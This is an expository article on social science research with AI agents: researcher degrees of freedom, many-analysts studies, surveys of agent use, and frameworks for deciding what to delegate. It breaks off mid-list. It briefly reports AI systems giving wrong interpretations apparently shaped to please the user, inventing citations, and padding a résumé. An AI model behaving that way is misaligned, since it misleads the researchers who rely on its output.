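# Human judgement and autonomous AI tools in social science: collaborator or replacement?

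## Background: from statistical software to agents that run whole studies

Social scientists have used computers for half a century, at first for arithmetic and later for gathering data and sorting text. Since about 2024 they have also had AI agents, systems built on large language models (the technology behind ChatGPT) that carry out many steps by themselves, using files, code and the web. A researcher can give an agent a dataset and a question and get back a draft article. Researchers now have to decide which parts of a study to hand over, and they disagree on whether to treat agents as tools, collaborators or replacements.

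### The decisions inside a study

A project usually passes through six stages. Researchers choose a question, design a study that could answer it, obtain data, analyse them, interpret the result and write the paper. The order is looser in practice, because researchers often find that a dataset lacks a variable they need.

Every stage of a study involves decisions. Suppose a sociologist wants to know whether education makes people more active in politics. She must decide whether political activity means only voting or also includes petitions and protest. She can compare graduates with non-graduates in one survey, or look for a school reform that kept some pupils in school a year longer than others. Once she has the data, she must decide how to handle respondents who skipped the question on voting and whether to adjust for parents' income. If graduates are four percentage points more likely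 to vote, she must judge whether that is a lot. Many of these decisions are judgement calls, which have more than one defensible answer and which a researcher settles by experience and values.

Research design matters most for questions about causes. Graduates vote more, for example, but that might be only because they tend to have better-off parents. An identification strategy is the argument and design that let researchers infer causes, not just correlations, from data. In *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, Huntington-Klein and Portner (2025) asked whether a US immigration programme, Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals, made the people it covered more likely to work full-time. One way to answer is to compare how employment changed in the covered group with how it changed in a group outside the programme, which stands in for what would have happened to the covered group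 without the policy. A regression can't prove that the second group is a fair stand-in, so someone has to argue that it is from knowledge of the case.

Methodologists call the open choices in a study "researcher degrees of freedom". Wicherts, Veldkamp and colleagues (2016), in *Degrees of Freedom in Planning, Running, Analyzing, and Reporting Psychological Studies*, listed 34 of them, from the wording of the hypothesis to the final report. Analysis alone accounts for at least 15 in a typical psychology experiment, according to *The Weak Spots in Contemporary Science (and How to Fix Them)*. These include which subjects to exclude, how to treat outliers and missing answers, and how to score the outcome.

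Some researchers use that freedom to get the result they want. A p-value is the probability of seeing data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no real effect, and by convention a value under 0.05 counts as "significant". *Big little lies* defines p-hacking as anything a researcher does to turn a non-significant p-value into a significant one. *The psychology of experimental psychologists* gives the example of a researcher who tests four correlations when no real association exists. The chance that all four come out non-significant is 0.95 to the fourth power, or 0.815, so the chance of at least one false finding is 18.5 per cent, even if the researcher drops no outliers. The usual safeguard is the robustness check, which reruns the analysis with one or two choices altered to see whether the result holds. This helps, but the author picks the alterations, and authors who describe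 the results as "qualitatively similar" rarely give a number to show how similar they are.

### Seventy-three teams, one hypothesis

Honest researchers with no stake in the result also reach different conclusions. The evidence comes from many-analysts studies, in which independent teams test the same hypothesis on the same data. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) asked 73 teams, with 161 researchers in all, to test a long-standing hypothesis in political economy, that immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. Every team got the same international survey, with usable data for 31 countries and up to five waves between 1985 and 2016, along with figures on immigration to each country. The organisers removed the usual motives for p-hacking by making everyone who finished a co-author,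 whatever they found, and by having teams submit their analysis plans before running them.

The 71 teams that produced numerical results ran 1,253 models, no two of them identical. A little over half of the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero, a quarter were significantly negative and 17 per cent were significantly positive. The teams gave 89 verdicts, because some judged two measures of immigration separately. They rejected the hypothesis in 54, supported it in 23, and concluded in 12 that these data could not test it. Breznau and colleagues then coded the modelling decisions and tried to predict the estimates from the decisions that at least three teams had made. These explained 2.6 per cent of the variance, and the researchers' expertise and prior beliefs explained at most another 1.2 per cent.

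This is less alarming than it sounds. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, pointed out that the teams were testing several hypotheses, since they could combine six policy outcomes with at least two measures of immigration. Most estimates also fell in a narrow band around zero, and much of the spread was among models run by the same team. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, put the share of variance between teams at 11.2 per cent, and so conceded much of that last point. The teams still reached different verdicts, however, and most readers remember a paper for its verdict. Engzell's first objection also shows a need for judgement, because if one sentence about immigration contains several hypotheses, someone has to decide which of them the study is about, and the survey data do not settle that.

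Researchers disagree about whether politics influences such decisions. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalysed the same material and found that teams favourable to immigration reported more positive effects than teams opposed to it, and that five design decisions accounted for about two thirds of the gap. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, used the same data and attributed the result to a coding error that had in effect excluded 80 data points from four teams. Once they corrected it, the ideology effect was no longer significant. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, deny that there was an error.

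One contested hypothesis may not represent the rest of the field. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026) sampled 100 published studies and had at least five analysts rework one claim from each, producing 504 reanalyses. Of these, 74 per cent reached the original conclusion, 24 per cent found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2 per cent found the opposite effect. Effect sizes held up less well, with about a third of the new estimates falling within 0.05 standard deviations of the original. Analysts therefore probably disagreed more in the immigration study than they would about most published results, but ordinary results also depend to some degree on who did the analysis.

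Part of that dependence starts before anyone fits a model. Huntington-Klein and Portner had 146 teams answer their employment question three times, first with few constraints, then with a prescribed design, and finally with the same design plus data the organisers had cleaned. The middle half of the estimates spanned 3.1 percentage points in the first round, 4.0 in the second (some teams did not fully follow the design) and 2.4 in the third. The final narrowing was not statistically significant, so it only suggests that data cleaning contributes to the spread, but cleaning is the kind of chore researchers are glad to hand over.

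### Four waves of automation

So far, researchers have mostly handed routine tasks to machines. In *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming*, the sociologist Zhang (2026) divides the history of this automation into four waves. Between the 1970s and the 1990s, statistical packages such as SPSS and Stata took over computation and left reasoning and interpretation to people. In the 2000s, web scraping, online surveys and linked administrative records automated much of data collection, but researchers still designed the studies and interpreted the results. In the 2010s, software began to classify documents and identify their topics in bulk, while people still handled theory and framing. The fourth wave, from about 2024, automates multi-step reasoning to produce work such as research designs, identification strategies and sections of manuscripts. Zhang's table lists what this wave leaves to humans only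 as an "open question".

The scheme slightly oversimplifies the early waves, because defaults in statistical software settled questions of judgement long before anyone described software as reasoning. For example, Stata's standard regression command drops every respondent who has a missing value on any variable in the model, unless the user arranges otherwise. But such a default affects only one step. As Zhang stresses, an agent works across stages, so a choice it makes while reading the literature can affect both the analysis and the text.

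### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot answers one message at a time and leaves the user to act on the answer. If the sociologist asks one how education relates to political participation in her survey, it can suggest a method and write some code. She then runs the code in a statistics program and, if it fails, copies the error message back into the chat. With an agent, she doesn't have to do these steps. The language model writes a command, the computer runs it and returns the output, and the model writes the next command, repeating until the task is complete. Many chat products can now also search the web or run code, so the distinction between a chatbot and an agent depends more on how the tool is working than on which product it is.

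In *Agentic AI and Social Science Research Practice*, the political scientist Pepinsky describes what happens when the same request goes to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can write and run analysis code. The agent loads the file, examines how the data are structured, and cleans them using the codebook, which explains what each variable and value means. Then it fits regression models, following the user's specification if there is one and otherwise guessing, usually correctly in Pepinsky's experience. Finally, it draws graphs and saves publication-ready tables.

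By that point the agent has gone through most of the sociologist's list. It dropped the respondents who skipped the voting question when it cleaned the data, and it chose how to define participation and whether to include parents' income when it ran the regression. She may have made none of these choices herself, and she may not know they existed unless she reads the script.

An agent will also write an interpretation of the results, sometimes without being asked. Pepinsky estimated that, with a dataset and a codebook, he could have an article draft in ten minutes. In several of his tests, however, Claude Code gave provocative but wrong interpretations of basic regression results, and he suspected that the interpretations were guesses at what he wanted to hear. These are one user's impressions from January 2026, and Anthropic has released several stronger models since.

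Other systems are designed to carry out the whole sequence. Zhang built scholar-skill, a plug-in for Claude Code that runs from the first idea to journal submission in 18 phases. It selects from thirteen identification strategies, simulates peer reviewers, and has five points at which a run cannot continue until it meets minimum standards. When data are available, it does all the analysis tasks itself. S-Researcher, presented in *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026), is built on a social simulation engine and goes from experiment design to written report, and researchers can intervene in each module. Such work is cheap. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, put the cost of one agent's analysis at about $1.68 and the time at 15 minutes. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, could run the immigration task from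 the 73-team study 20 times on each of two agents.

### Tool, collaborator or replacement

People in this debate often use the words "tool", "collaborator" and "replacement" loosely. The easiest way to tell them apart is to ask who makes the research decisions and who is responsible for the result.

| | Who does the work | Who makes the research decisions | Who answers for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
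| Tool | The system, on tasks a person sets | People | People |
| Collaborator | Both; the system also offers ideas and criticism | People | People |
| Replacement | The system | The system | People, in name |

Lotz and Wenzel (2026), in *Research with AI Agents*, take the tool position. They argue that the value of a result can't be judged from the use of an agent alone, and that humans remain the responsible authors, who decide what to delegate to the AI system and how to review its output. The collaborator position differs less from this than the table suggests, because people still make the decisions, though partly among options the system proposes.

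Other writers classify AI systems by what the software can do. *The Agentification of Scientific Research* (2026) describes AI as moving from tool to collaborator as it becomes more autonomous and continuous, gaining access to researchers' instruments and accumulating experience across a project. *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of system: those that find relevant material and leave the scholarly judgement to the researcher, those that generate the research questions under human guidance, and those, such as AI Scientist, that take the researcher out of the process altogether. These descriptions of software are useful, but they do not determine who is in charge of a particular study, because a researcher who lets a highly autonomous agent run overnight can still reject half its choices in the morning.

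Replacement can also happen gradually. *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) treats it as a redistribution of agency across the research process. The deeper risk it identifies is that researchers shift from creators to curators, who remain responsible for intellectual work they no longer do. Software has no job or reputation to lose over a wrong result, so the named author answers for decisions she did not make.

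The same program can fill any of these roles. Zhang describes a researcher who has scholar-skill generate five candidate questions and picks the most theoretically interesting one. Another accepts the first suggestion without evaluating it. The second researcher has left the decision to the program, and the finished paper may not show this.

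## How social scientists divide the work between themselves and AI

A finished paper seldom shows who made the decisions behind it, so most of the evidence on how researchers divide the work comes from asking or observing them. Researchers fairly consistently say they will hand over code, summaries and formatting but want to keep the research question, the interpretation and the final check for themselves. It is less certain that they do so in practice. Several writers have also proposed rules for dividing the work, which are similar for the easy cases but differ on some routine tasks, such as deciding how to weight a survey.

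### What researchers say they would keep

*Social Scientists on the Role of AI in Research* (Chakravorti, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is one of the more detailed studies, though it dates from before coding agents spread. The team picked 30 universities at random from the top 100 in a US ranking and emailed 8,000 researchers there, from graduate students to full professors, in economics, political science, education, psychology, sociology and marketing. Half of them, chosen at random, received a questionnaire about "artificial intelligence". The other half received the same questions about "machine learning", which social scientists mostly take to mean statistical methods that classify and predict. Because the split was random, a gap between the two sets of answers should reflect the wording and not the people.

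The team received 284 complete answers, 143 about AI and 141 about machine learning. Respondents knew AI better than machine learning and used it somewhat more. In the AI group, 27 per cent had never used AI in research, while 40 per cent of the machine learning group had never used machine learning. But about 52 per cent reported high or very high acceptance of machine learning in their field, compared with 36 per cent for AI, and 42 per cent called machine learning very useful, compared with 28 per cent for AI.

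Chakravorti and colleagues attribute this to trust. Their evidence comes from the open-ended answers and 15 follow-up interviews, since the scored questions covered only familiarity, use, acceptance and usefulness. Most interviewees thought of ChatGPT and similar systems when they heard "AI". One survey respondent was comfortable with machine learning in which researchers train the model, but deeply sceptical of generative AI built by companies on data outsiders can't inspect. Others also worried about machine learning, mainly because its models are getting harder to interpret, but they raised fewer ethical objections to it than to generative AI.

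Only 3.56 per cent of the people invited gave usable answers, and those with strong views about AI were probably more likely to reply, so the percentages are a poor guide to what social scientists in general think. The comparison between the two wordings is more reliable because the groups were almost equal in size and similar in age, rank and gender.

Two of the fears respondents expressed matter most for the division of work. One is deskilling, which means losing a skill, or never learning it, because a machine does the work instead. Respondents worried especially about students who might never learn to fix their own code or assess data critically. The other is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, even when it conflicts with what one knows. An assistant professor of sociology described a student who had ChatGPT write her résumé, didn't review it,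 and then asked him for a recommendation letter. The résumé credited her with papers, analyses and theoretical models she had not produced. By contrast, a psychology doctoral student's team extracts information from 50 papers by hand, compares the AI system's answers with the team's own, and lets the system process another 1,000 papers only once it reaches 99 per cent accuracy.

The researchers asked respondents to imagine AI or machine learning complementing or collaborating with human researchers, to find out how they saw the role of human judgement. Respondents wanted people to decide which questions are important and which policies are appropriate, because these decisions depend on values. They wanted people to handle theory and interpretation, because both require historical and social context, and to make ethical decisions, such as how to protect participants, because they thought these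 call for empathy and moral responsibility. They also wanted people to validate the results, especially in qualitative research, because even advanced systems make errors and miss context. Some added that research needs passion, which keeps people working on difficult problems.

Respondents who said that AI cannot reason deeply or draw complex causal inferences were describing the chatbots of 2025 or earlier, and better systems could prove them wrong. But the view that people should decide which questions matter doesn't depend on what the software can do. Chakravorti and colleagues report both reasons as a consistent message, without saying how many people gave each. Eleven of the 15 interviewees were doctoral students, who have had less time than their professors to learn to judge which questions matter.

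The study ends with a call to treat AI as a collaborator, not a replacement for human insight. Many respondents already welcomed help with coding data, summarising literature and drafting code, but held that some judgements must stay human. The study also cites earlier work on automation bias, which found that people come to defer to systems over time, even against their own expertise. A sensible division of work may therefore not last without support. The study recommends that developers build some friction into their tools, for example by requiring a person to validate the output, and that researchers use AI as an assistant and document what it did.

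The recommendations are reasonable, but the survey supports the word "collaborator" less than it seems to. People asked to imagine collaborating with AI are unlikely to describe it taking over. Scholars also have an interest in believing that scholarly judgement is irreplaceable. Most of the help respondents welcomed, such as proofreading, literature summaries and outlines, is closer to using a tool than to collaborating.

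### What they hand over in practice

Coding agents have since changed which tasks researchers can delegate. In 2022, as Pepinsky points out, a researcher with a dataset and an analysis plan still had to know how to load and clean the data and how to turn the plan into code. Anyone who did that work had to make the small decisions it involved, even if they made them badly.

The best figures on who uses coding agents come from Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026. Of these, 81 per cent had used generative AI in their research, but only 20 per cent used a coding agent more than once a week. Anthropic sells the coding agent that was most popular among the respondents.

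Use of agents varied much more between groups than use of AI in general:

| Group | Regular use of coding agents, early 2026 |
|---|---|
| Economists | 39% |
| Political scientists | 25% |
| Public health and communication researchers | 6% |
| Education researchers | 4% |
| Doctoral students and postdocs | Just over 25% |
| Tenured professors | Less than half the rate of doctoral students and postdocs |

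Researchers with typically male names were more than twice as likely to use agents as those with typically female names. That gap remained when Anthropic compared people in the same discipline and at the same career stage, and it was slightly larger among those who had already tried AI. Researchers at top universities were 40 per cent more likely than others to use agents. Junior researchers also used agents more than senior ones, which fits the earlier survey, in which doctoral students accepted AI more readily than anyone senior to them. The people who delegate most to agents therefore tend to have the least experience of judging the results.

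These figures probably overstate use in the social sciences as a whole. The recruitment notice from Lyttelton and Wilmers, who ran the survey from MIT, required participants to work with quantitative data and to have had an empirical paper in the previous six months, which excluded ethnographers and most other qualitative researchers. The invitation also offered possible access to paid Claude accounts. Anthropic expects that respondents used AI more, and were more hopeful about it, than those who did not reply.

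The tasks social scientists gave to AI appear to match those researchers had said they would hand over. Among users of coding agents, 97 per cent used AI to write code, as did 77 per cent of those who used only other kinds of AI. Editing came next, followed by advice on methods and background on earlier research. Only a third of all AI users had used it to draft prose. But "writing code" covers more with an agent than with a chatbot, because the agent may also make research decisions. A questionnaire would miss this difference if researchers ticked "code" in both cases.

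Respondents were much more hopeful about AI's effect on their output than about its effect on their discipline. When asked to rate from 1 to 10 whether AI makes social scientists more productive at writing publishable papers, 88 per cent gave a score above 5. Yet 70 per cent rated that effect higher than the effect on the social sciences as a whole, and very few rated it lower, even though the group leans towards enthusiasts. Anthropic suggests that respondents may fear congestion, or colleagues who use AI for selective reporting, but these are guesses.

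By October 2026, regular use of agents had doubled to 40 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026). The figure covers people who had agreed to take part in a study of AI use that gave 400 randomly chosen researchers free access to Claude Code. Even so, more than a small minority of quantitative researchers now delegate work to agents.

The think-aloud study *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* comes closer than surveys can to showing how people handle an AI system's answers. Fifteen researchers voiced their reasoning while they explored a body of literature, picked out promising lines of research and developed questions for a new study. They used Research Rabbit, which finds papers through citation networks, and Elicit, which summarises papers and answers questions about them. Few of the participants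 were social scientists (their fields ranged from astrophysics to the history of industrial labour), and neither tool is a coding agent.

Nine of the 15 participants kept judgements of value, relevance and correctness for themselves, and ten restricted AI to organising and preparatory work. One reason, noticed by seven participants, was that the tools sounded equally confident whether or not a question had a clear answer, so their tone gave no clue to which answers needed checking. Eight checked names, dates and citations by hand, sometimes more than once, which used up part of the time they had saved. All 15 also relied on signs of credibility, such as whether they recognised an author. This works in a field one already knows, but the participants found the tools most useful in unfamiliar fields. Many of them had learned to do research before these tools existed, so newcomers may check less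 well.

Participants differed on what counts as preparatory work. One, whom the study describes as limiting AI to low-stakes tasks, had used it for background reading and for "finding a research gap", which is a large part of choosing a question. Another hesitated to use AI even for a literature review, because to her a review explains how her own research builds on earlier work. Both could say they keep the intellectual core of a project for themselves, but they would mean different things by it.

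The same blur seems to occur on a larger scale in the natural sciences. *Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), analysed more than half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 scientists in fields such as biology, physics and computer science. The scientists often asked ChatGPT to propose what to investigate when they were exploring directions, but when they were developing a specific question, they usually supplied the idea and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it. Even if scientists reject every proposal, ChatGPT has helped decide which options they consider. They asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and more often when the task required more expertise. The messages don't show how carefully they checked the other answers by other means.

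### Rules for drawing the line

If researchers can't rely on a shared sense of what is core, they need another way to sort tasks. Zhang proposes sorting them by how codifiable they are and how much tacit knowledge they require. A task is codifiable to the extent that someone can break it down into explicit steps and rules. Tacit knowledge is know-how that a person cannot fully write down, such as a sense of which debates in a subfield are settled. The more codifiable a task is and the less tacit knowledge it requires, the more safely a researcher can delegate it.

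Together the two properties define four types of task. Execution, such as running regressions and drawing graphs, is easy to codify and needs little tacit knowledge, so Zhang would hand it to AI. AI can also draft text for communication, which includes writing prose and answering reviewers, but Zhang calls this a "dangerous middle zone" because the text may read well and still contain errors that only an expert would notice. In planning, such as choosing an identification strategy, AI can generate options, but the researcher makes the choice. Zhang would let AI only assist with formulation, which means finding a new question or recognising that existing theories don't fit.

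The boundary between human and AI work therefore runs within every stage of a study rather than between stages. A rule like "people design, AI analyses" would be wrong about both design and analysis. Analysis includes codifiable work such as running a regression, but it also requires judging whether the comparison group is fair, which can't be codified. The search for a question also includes codifiable work, such as combing databases for earlier studies.

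The scheme improves on a division by stages, but it is unclear about who makes an important decision, the choice of method. Zhang lists choosing an identification strategy under planning, where the researcher must own the decision. But his summary of what to delegate lists "method selection" alongside writing code, as something to hand over with oversight. These are consistent only if oversight means that the researcher chooses the method, which leaves little to delegate except the code.

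Some tacit knowledge helps a paper get published without making it more accurate, such as Zhang's example of knowing whether an editor is sympathetic to a certain kind of argument. Knowing that people in a certain town tend to misread a survey question does make the result more accurate, which is a better reason to keep a human involved. Zhang acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the framework with users and that it draws only on his own scholar-skill.

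Zhang also warns that someone who took no part in producing an output cannot reliably verify it. This is too strong as a general claim, since a librarian can confirm that forty references exist without having compiled the list. Zhang's examples support the narrower, more plausible claim that some checks require experience of the task. A researcher who has never coded an interview by hand will struggle to tell whether an AI system's list of themes captures what people meant.

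Wu, Ziems and colleagues (2026), in *When Does AI Augment Work?*, divide the work by asking whether a qualified person could inspect the output and spot a failure, whether anyone could correct an error before it does serious harm, and how much depends on the decision. They propose giving agents work that is reversible, easy to inspect and better done at scale, while people keep authority over goals, validity, interpretation and any consequential use of the findings. The paper came out of a workshop of academics, companies and public bodies, so this division is a reasoned proposal, not an experimental result.

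Their test is easier to apply than Zhang's because a researcher can usually tell whether she could undo a step, while tacit knowledge is hard to measure. But whether an output can be inspected depends on who is inspecting it. Wu and colleagues recognise this and say that human oversight is meaningful only if the reviewer has the competence, time, information and authority to overrule the system. A supervisor with ten minutes to review 900 lines of code does not meet these conditions, even if she has the authority.

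Huang (2026), in *From Labor to Collaboration*, proposes a seven-stage workflow for research on existing data, from planning to reference management. At each stage, the human makes research judgements and ethical decisions, the AI agent finds information and generates text, and the output must be something a person can verify. Huang tried the workflow on records of 7,729 conversations with Claude in Taiwan and identified three modes of working: direct execution, iterative refinement and human-led work. According to Huang, people remain irreplaceable in formulating questions, interpreting theory, reasoning about context and reflecting on ethics.

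A single project by the workflow's designer can show that the workflow is usable, but not that it produces better research than another arrangement. Huang cites outside support from the political scientists Straus and Hall, who checked an AI replication of a paper on postal voting. All 12 regression coefficients matched the original to three decimal places, but the agent did noticeably worse on new analyses that went beyond the paper. This result fits a division in which people design the research and agents execute it. However, it shows where one system was weak in early 2026, and a better agent could change which tasks are left to people.

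Some existing systems divide the work differently. In *Agent-Driven Corpus Linguistics* (2026), which concerns the study of language through large collections of text, the human gives a direction and reviews a report at the end. The agent forms the hypotheses, queries the texts, interprets the results and decides when it has enough evidence. The paper describes this as legwork, though it includes the interpretation that Huang and Wu and colleagues reserve for people. The human reviewer can remove a conclusion but sees only the hypotheses that the agent tested.

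The system in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) splits a study among eight specialised agents and stops at three points for a human to decide on the question, review the identification strategy and decide whether to publish. Zhang would object that judgement also matters between those points, but the system has one advantage over his scheme because it specifies when the researcher must decide. She commits to a question and a strategy before she sees the results that depend on them.

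### One survey, sorted by the rules

An invented project shows how far these rules determine who does which task. Suppose a sociologist wants to know whether people who work from home are less involved in their neighbourhoods. She surveys 2,000 adults about the clubs and groups they belong to and includes an open question about what keeps them from joining in. An AI interviewer asks follow-up questions. She then weights the data, counting the answers of under-represented groups more heavily, and compares home workers with everyone else. None of the three frameworks mentions all of these tasks, so some of the answers below follow from a general principle rather than an explicit statement.

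| Task | Zhang | Huang | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the question | Researcher, with AI assisting | Researcher | Researcher |
| Summarise earlier studies | AI | Shared | AI, if she can check it against the studies |
| Define "involved" | Researcher, from options AI offers | Researcher | Researcher; AI reviews the wording |
| Ask follow-up questions | No clear answer | No answer | AI, within approved limits |
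| Sort the open answers into categories | No clear answer | No clear answer | AI makes a first pass; researcher approves |
| Clean the data | AI | AI | AI, with the researcher inspecting errors |
| Choose the weights | AI, with oversight | Researcher | Researcher |
| Run the regression | AI | AI | AI |
| Interpret the result | Researcher | Researcher | Researcher |

The frameworks agree on who should choose the question, run the regression and interpret the result, but most researchers would have agreed on those tasks without them. They disagree about survey weights. Calculating weights is codifiable, and standard software does it in seconds, but someone has to choose which characteristics to weight on. If graduates answered the survey more often than other people and also work from home more often, weights that use only age and sex will leave graduates overrepresented and overstate how many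 people work from home. On Zhang's criteria, choosing the characteristics looks like a choice of method, which she could delegate with oversight. Wu and colleagues treat it as a matter of validity and give it to the researcher. Their answer is better here because the weights determine which population the results represent, and the software doesn't flag a wrong choice.

Wu and colleagues would let an AI interviewer rephrase questions and probe further within limits that the researcher has approved. She can inspect the interview afterwards if she keeps a record, but she can't reverse it, because a respondent can't unhear a leading question about loneliness. Wu and colleagues recognise this danger. They argue that the interviewer becomes part of the measuring instrument, so a signature at the end gives little assurance, and they propose a pilot comparing it with a human interviewer and a fixed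 questionnaire. Until someone runs such a comparison, their own criterion of reversibility counts against their recommendation. Huang's workflow starts from existing data, so it offers no guidance on interviews. For Zhang, whether AI should ask follow-up questions would depend on how much tacit knowledge good ones take, which probably differs between a question about club membership and one about loneliness.

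The rules could mislead her about data cleaning, which looks like the safest task on the list to delegate. Survey researchers often remove people who answered too fast to have read the questions. Suppose the agent does this by dropping the 150 fastest respondents. The step is codifiable, appears as one line in the script, and is easy to undo. But the questionnaire asked several further questions about every group a person belongs to, so those who belong to none finished early because they had fewer questions to answer. If 600 of the 2,000 respondents (30 per cent) belong to no group, and 120 of them are among the 150 removed, the share who belong to no group falls to 480 out of 1,850 (26 per cent). If many of the 120 work from home, home workers will also look more involved in groups than they are.

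Under all three frameworks, this task goes largely to the agent. Wu and colleagues would have the researcher inspect errors, but a line that removes fast respondents doesn't look like an error. To spot the problem, she has to remember how the questionnaire branches and connect that with how long people took. Zhang calls this kind of knowledge tacit, although the researcher could have written it down in a sentence if she had known it would matter. A task can therefore seem fully codifiable until a fact about the study makes it require judgement, and a list of tasks drawn up in advance won't show when that happens.

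Timing also limits reversibility. Suppose she finds the line a week later, after the regression has shown no difference between home workers and others. She can restore the 150 people and rerun the regression, but she will then be choosing between two results she has already seen, and she may prefer one. Early commitment, as in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, guards against this, but only for the decisions it covers. A review of the identification strategy would catch the rule on fast respondents only if she had thought to include it.

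A rule for a single project cannot settle who should code the open answers, because the choice also affects how junior staff learn. Wu and colleagues want researchers to do the initial coding themselves, partly because people tend to anchor on an AI system's proposals and approve them too easily. They also point out that junior staff learn to recognise mistakes on the routine, checkable tasks that are best suited to delegation. Zhang likewise advises supervisors not to hand such tasks to AI until a student has mastered them. In this survey, the sociologist could let the agent sort all 2,000 answers and check a sample herself. She would probably catch most of its errors, because she has coded answers by hand before. Her research assistant, who may be doing the checking in a few years, has not, and would miss this chance to learn.

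## The arguments for collaborator, tool and replacement

Some reasons why people should make research decisions stop applying as AI improves. Others would hold even if AI did every research task better than people, because they concern the purpose of research and who is accountable for it. Writers often mix the two, so it is hard to tell which of their conclusions would no longer hold if AI were better.

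### Arguments that expire

In January 2026, Pepinsky thought that Claude Code would change social science. He also wrote that generative AI was still unusable for serious research that involves new prose, and that a language model asked for citations to support a theoretical argument would mix real ones with invented ones. These were complaints about particular products, and he had just changed his opinion of AI for coding because he tried a newer one.

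Some earlier critics made broader claims. *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* (Binz and colleagues, 2025), part of which dates from 2023, brought together four groups of researchers who disagreed about these systems. One group, Bender, Bergstrom and West, held that language models capture only how word forms are distributed in text, not the information people get from reading it, and expected specialised software to do better at most scientific tasks. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) points to a large set of new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science that OpenAI released in October 2026. All of them came from one of OpenAI's own models, and many have proofs that a computer can check. No computer can check an interpretation of survey answers in that way, so AI's success in mathematics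 doesn't settle how good it is at social science, but it does make it look risky to base a permanent rule on what language models can't do.

Palmer (2026), in *The Human Element in Social Science Research*, objects that language models tend to return the most typical text, which makes them poor at new ideas, and that they misreport what others have written. A colleague of Palmer's had seen a paper generated by Claude that misinterpreted a somewhat obscure theory, and only someone who had read deeply about the theory would have noticed. Better models could fix both problems. Palmer also argues that authors work out what they think by struggling through the literature, and writes to persuade or provoke other people, not a model. Better models would not affect these two reasons.

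Palmer doubts that models will ever fully replicate a human brain, even if they keep improving, but this is a forecast and may prove wrong. Palmer also argues that an all-knowing oracle should not be the goal, and that argument does not depend on how much the models improve.

### The case for collaboration

Advocates of collaboration rarely set out their whole argument in one place. Assembled from several of them, it has four premises:

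1. People and AI systems are good at different things, so a study that draws on both will usually be better than one that draws on either alone.
2. Someone has to answer for a study, and only people can.
3. Research benefits from people who see a problem differently, and a field in which everyone consults the same AI system will have a narrower range of ideas.
4. Research exists partly so that people understand the world, and they don't understand it if only a machine grasps the results.

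The conclusion is that AI should contribute work, ideas and criticism, while people keep the decisions and the responsibility.

The premise that humans and agents have complementary strengths is the one most likely to stop being true. Davidson (2026), in *A relational approach to agentic AI in social science research*, considers agents arguably better at coding, debugging and checking data than the vast majority of social scientists, while social scientists know their fields and have a sense of taste. Hall (2026), in *AI is already 10x-ing academic research. How do we get to 100x?*, describes a small test of combining these strengths. On the night of the Texas Senate primaries in March 2026, Hall and a colleague traded on prediction markets using their own statistical model and a dashboard that Claude Code had built for it, and made 24 per cent. They also built autonomous agents to trade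 the same markets, and these produced plausible reasoning but nothing usable. The test covered only one night and used the agents available that spring.

The premise about diversity may also stop being true. Heidari and Mohseni cite evidence that AI assistance makes people's ideas more alike, but they grant that this evidence applies to current tools and that more capable systems might deliberately vary their assumptions and methods.

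Accountability doesn't depend on skill in the same way. In the exchange that Binz and colleagues published, Botvinick and Gershman argued that humans are the only existing agents who control their own actions and voluntarily submit to a system that regulates them. However capable AI becomes, they would reserve for people the roles of choosing which problems to work on and understanding the answers. Choosing problems involves values that change over time. For example, psychiatrists once treated homosexuality as a disorder, and an AI system aligned with the views of that period would have had no reason to stop. Botvinick and Gershman want people, rather than AI, to revise such views.

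If AI became better at every task, accountability and understanding would be the main reasons left for people to stay involved. Both are reasons for people to keep making the decisions, which those who call AI a tool also want, so neither particularly supports calling it a collaborator.

### If AI were better at science

Heidari, who works on machine learning, and Mohseni, a philosopher, developed the argument from understanding most fully. They assume that AI does the main work of science more accurately and efficiently than people do, and with less bias, but they leave open whether such an AI would pursue human aims. They argue that if people should still lead research under those conditions, people should certainly lead it today.

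They ask readers to imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but never explains why. People would and should use its vaccines. But nobody could explain why a vaccine worked, or continue the work if the oracle disappeared. Someone would also still have to decide what to ask it.

They conclude from this that science has to aim, among other things, at "durable, collective human understanding of the world", and that human goals and values should guide the search for it. Understanding differs from knowledge because a person can know something on good authority without grasping it. A minister may know from a reliable adviser that a policy reduces truancy without knowing why. Heidari and Mohseni divide understanding into the abilities to explain claims and methods, to challenge and reject them, and to keep doing the work without depending on a particular AI system. Understanding is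 collective because no single person has to grasp everything, and durable only if each generation teaches the next.

Heidari and Mohseni give three reasons to care about understanding. It is valuable in itself. It lets a community notice and correct failures, including those of the AI systems the community relies on. It is also a condition of self-government, since people can't contest what they don't understand. Heidari and Mohseni accept that the need to catch failures would matter less if someone could independently verify that an AI system shared human aims, but the other two reasons would be unaffected.

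The principle leads to a test with two parts:

- **Human understanding.** Researchers may give AI a task only if the scientific community can still make sense of the results on its own, defend them and challenge them, and if it keeps the skills this takes.
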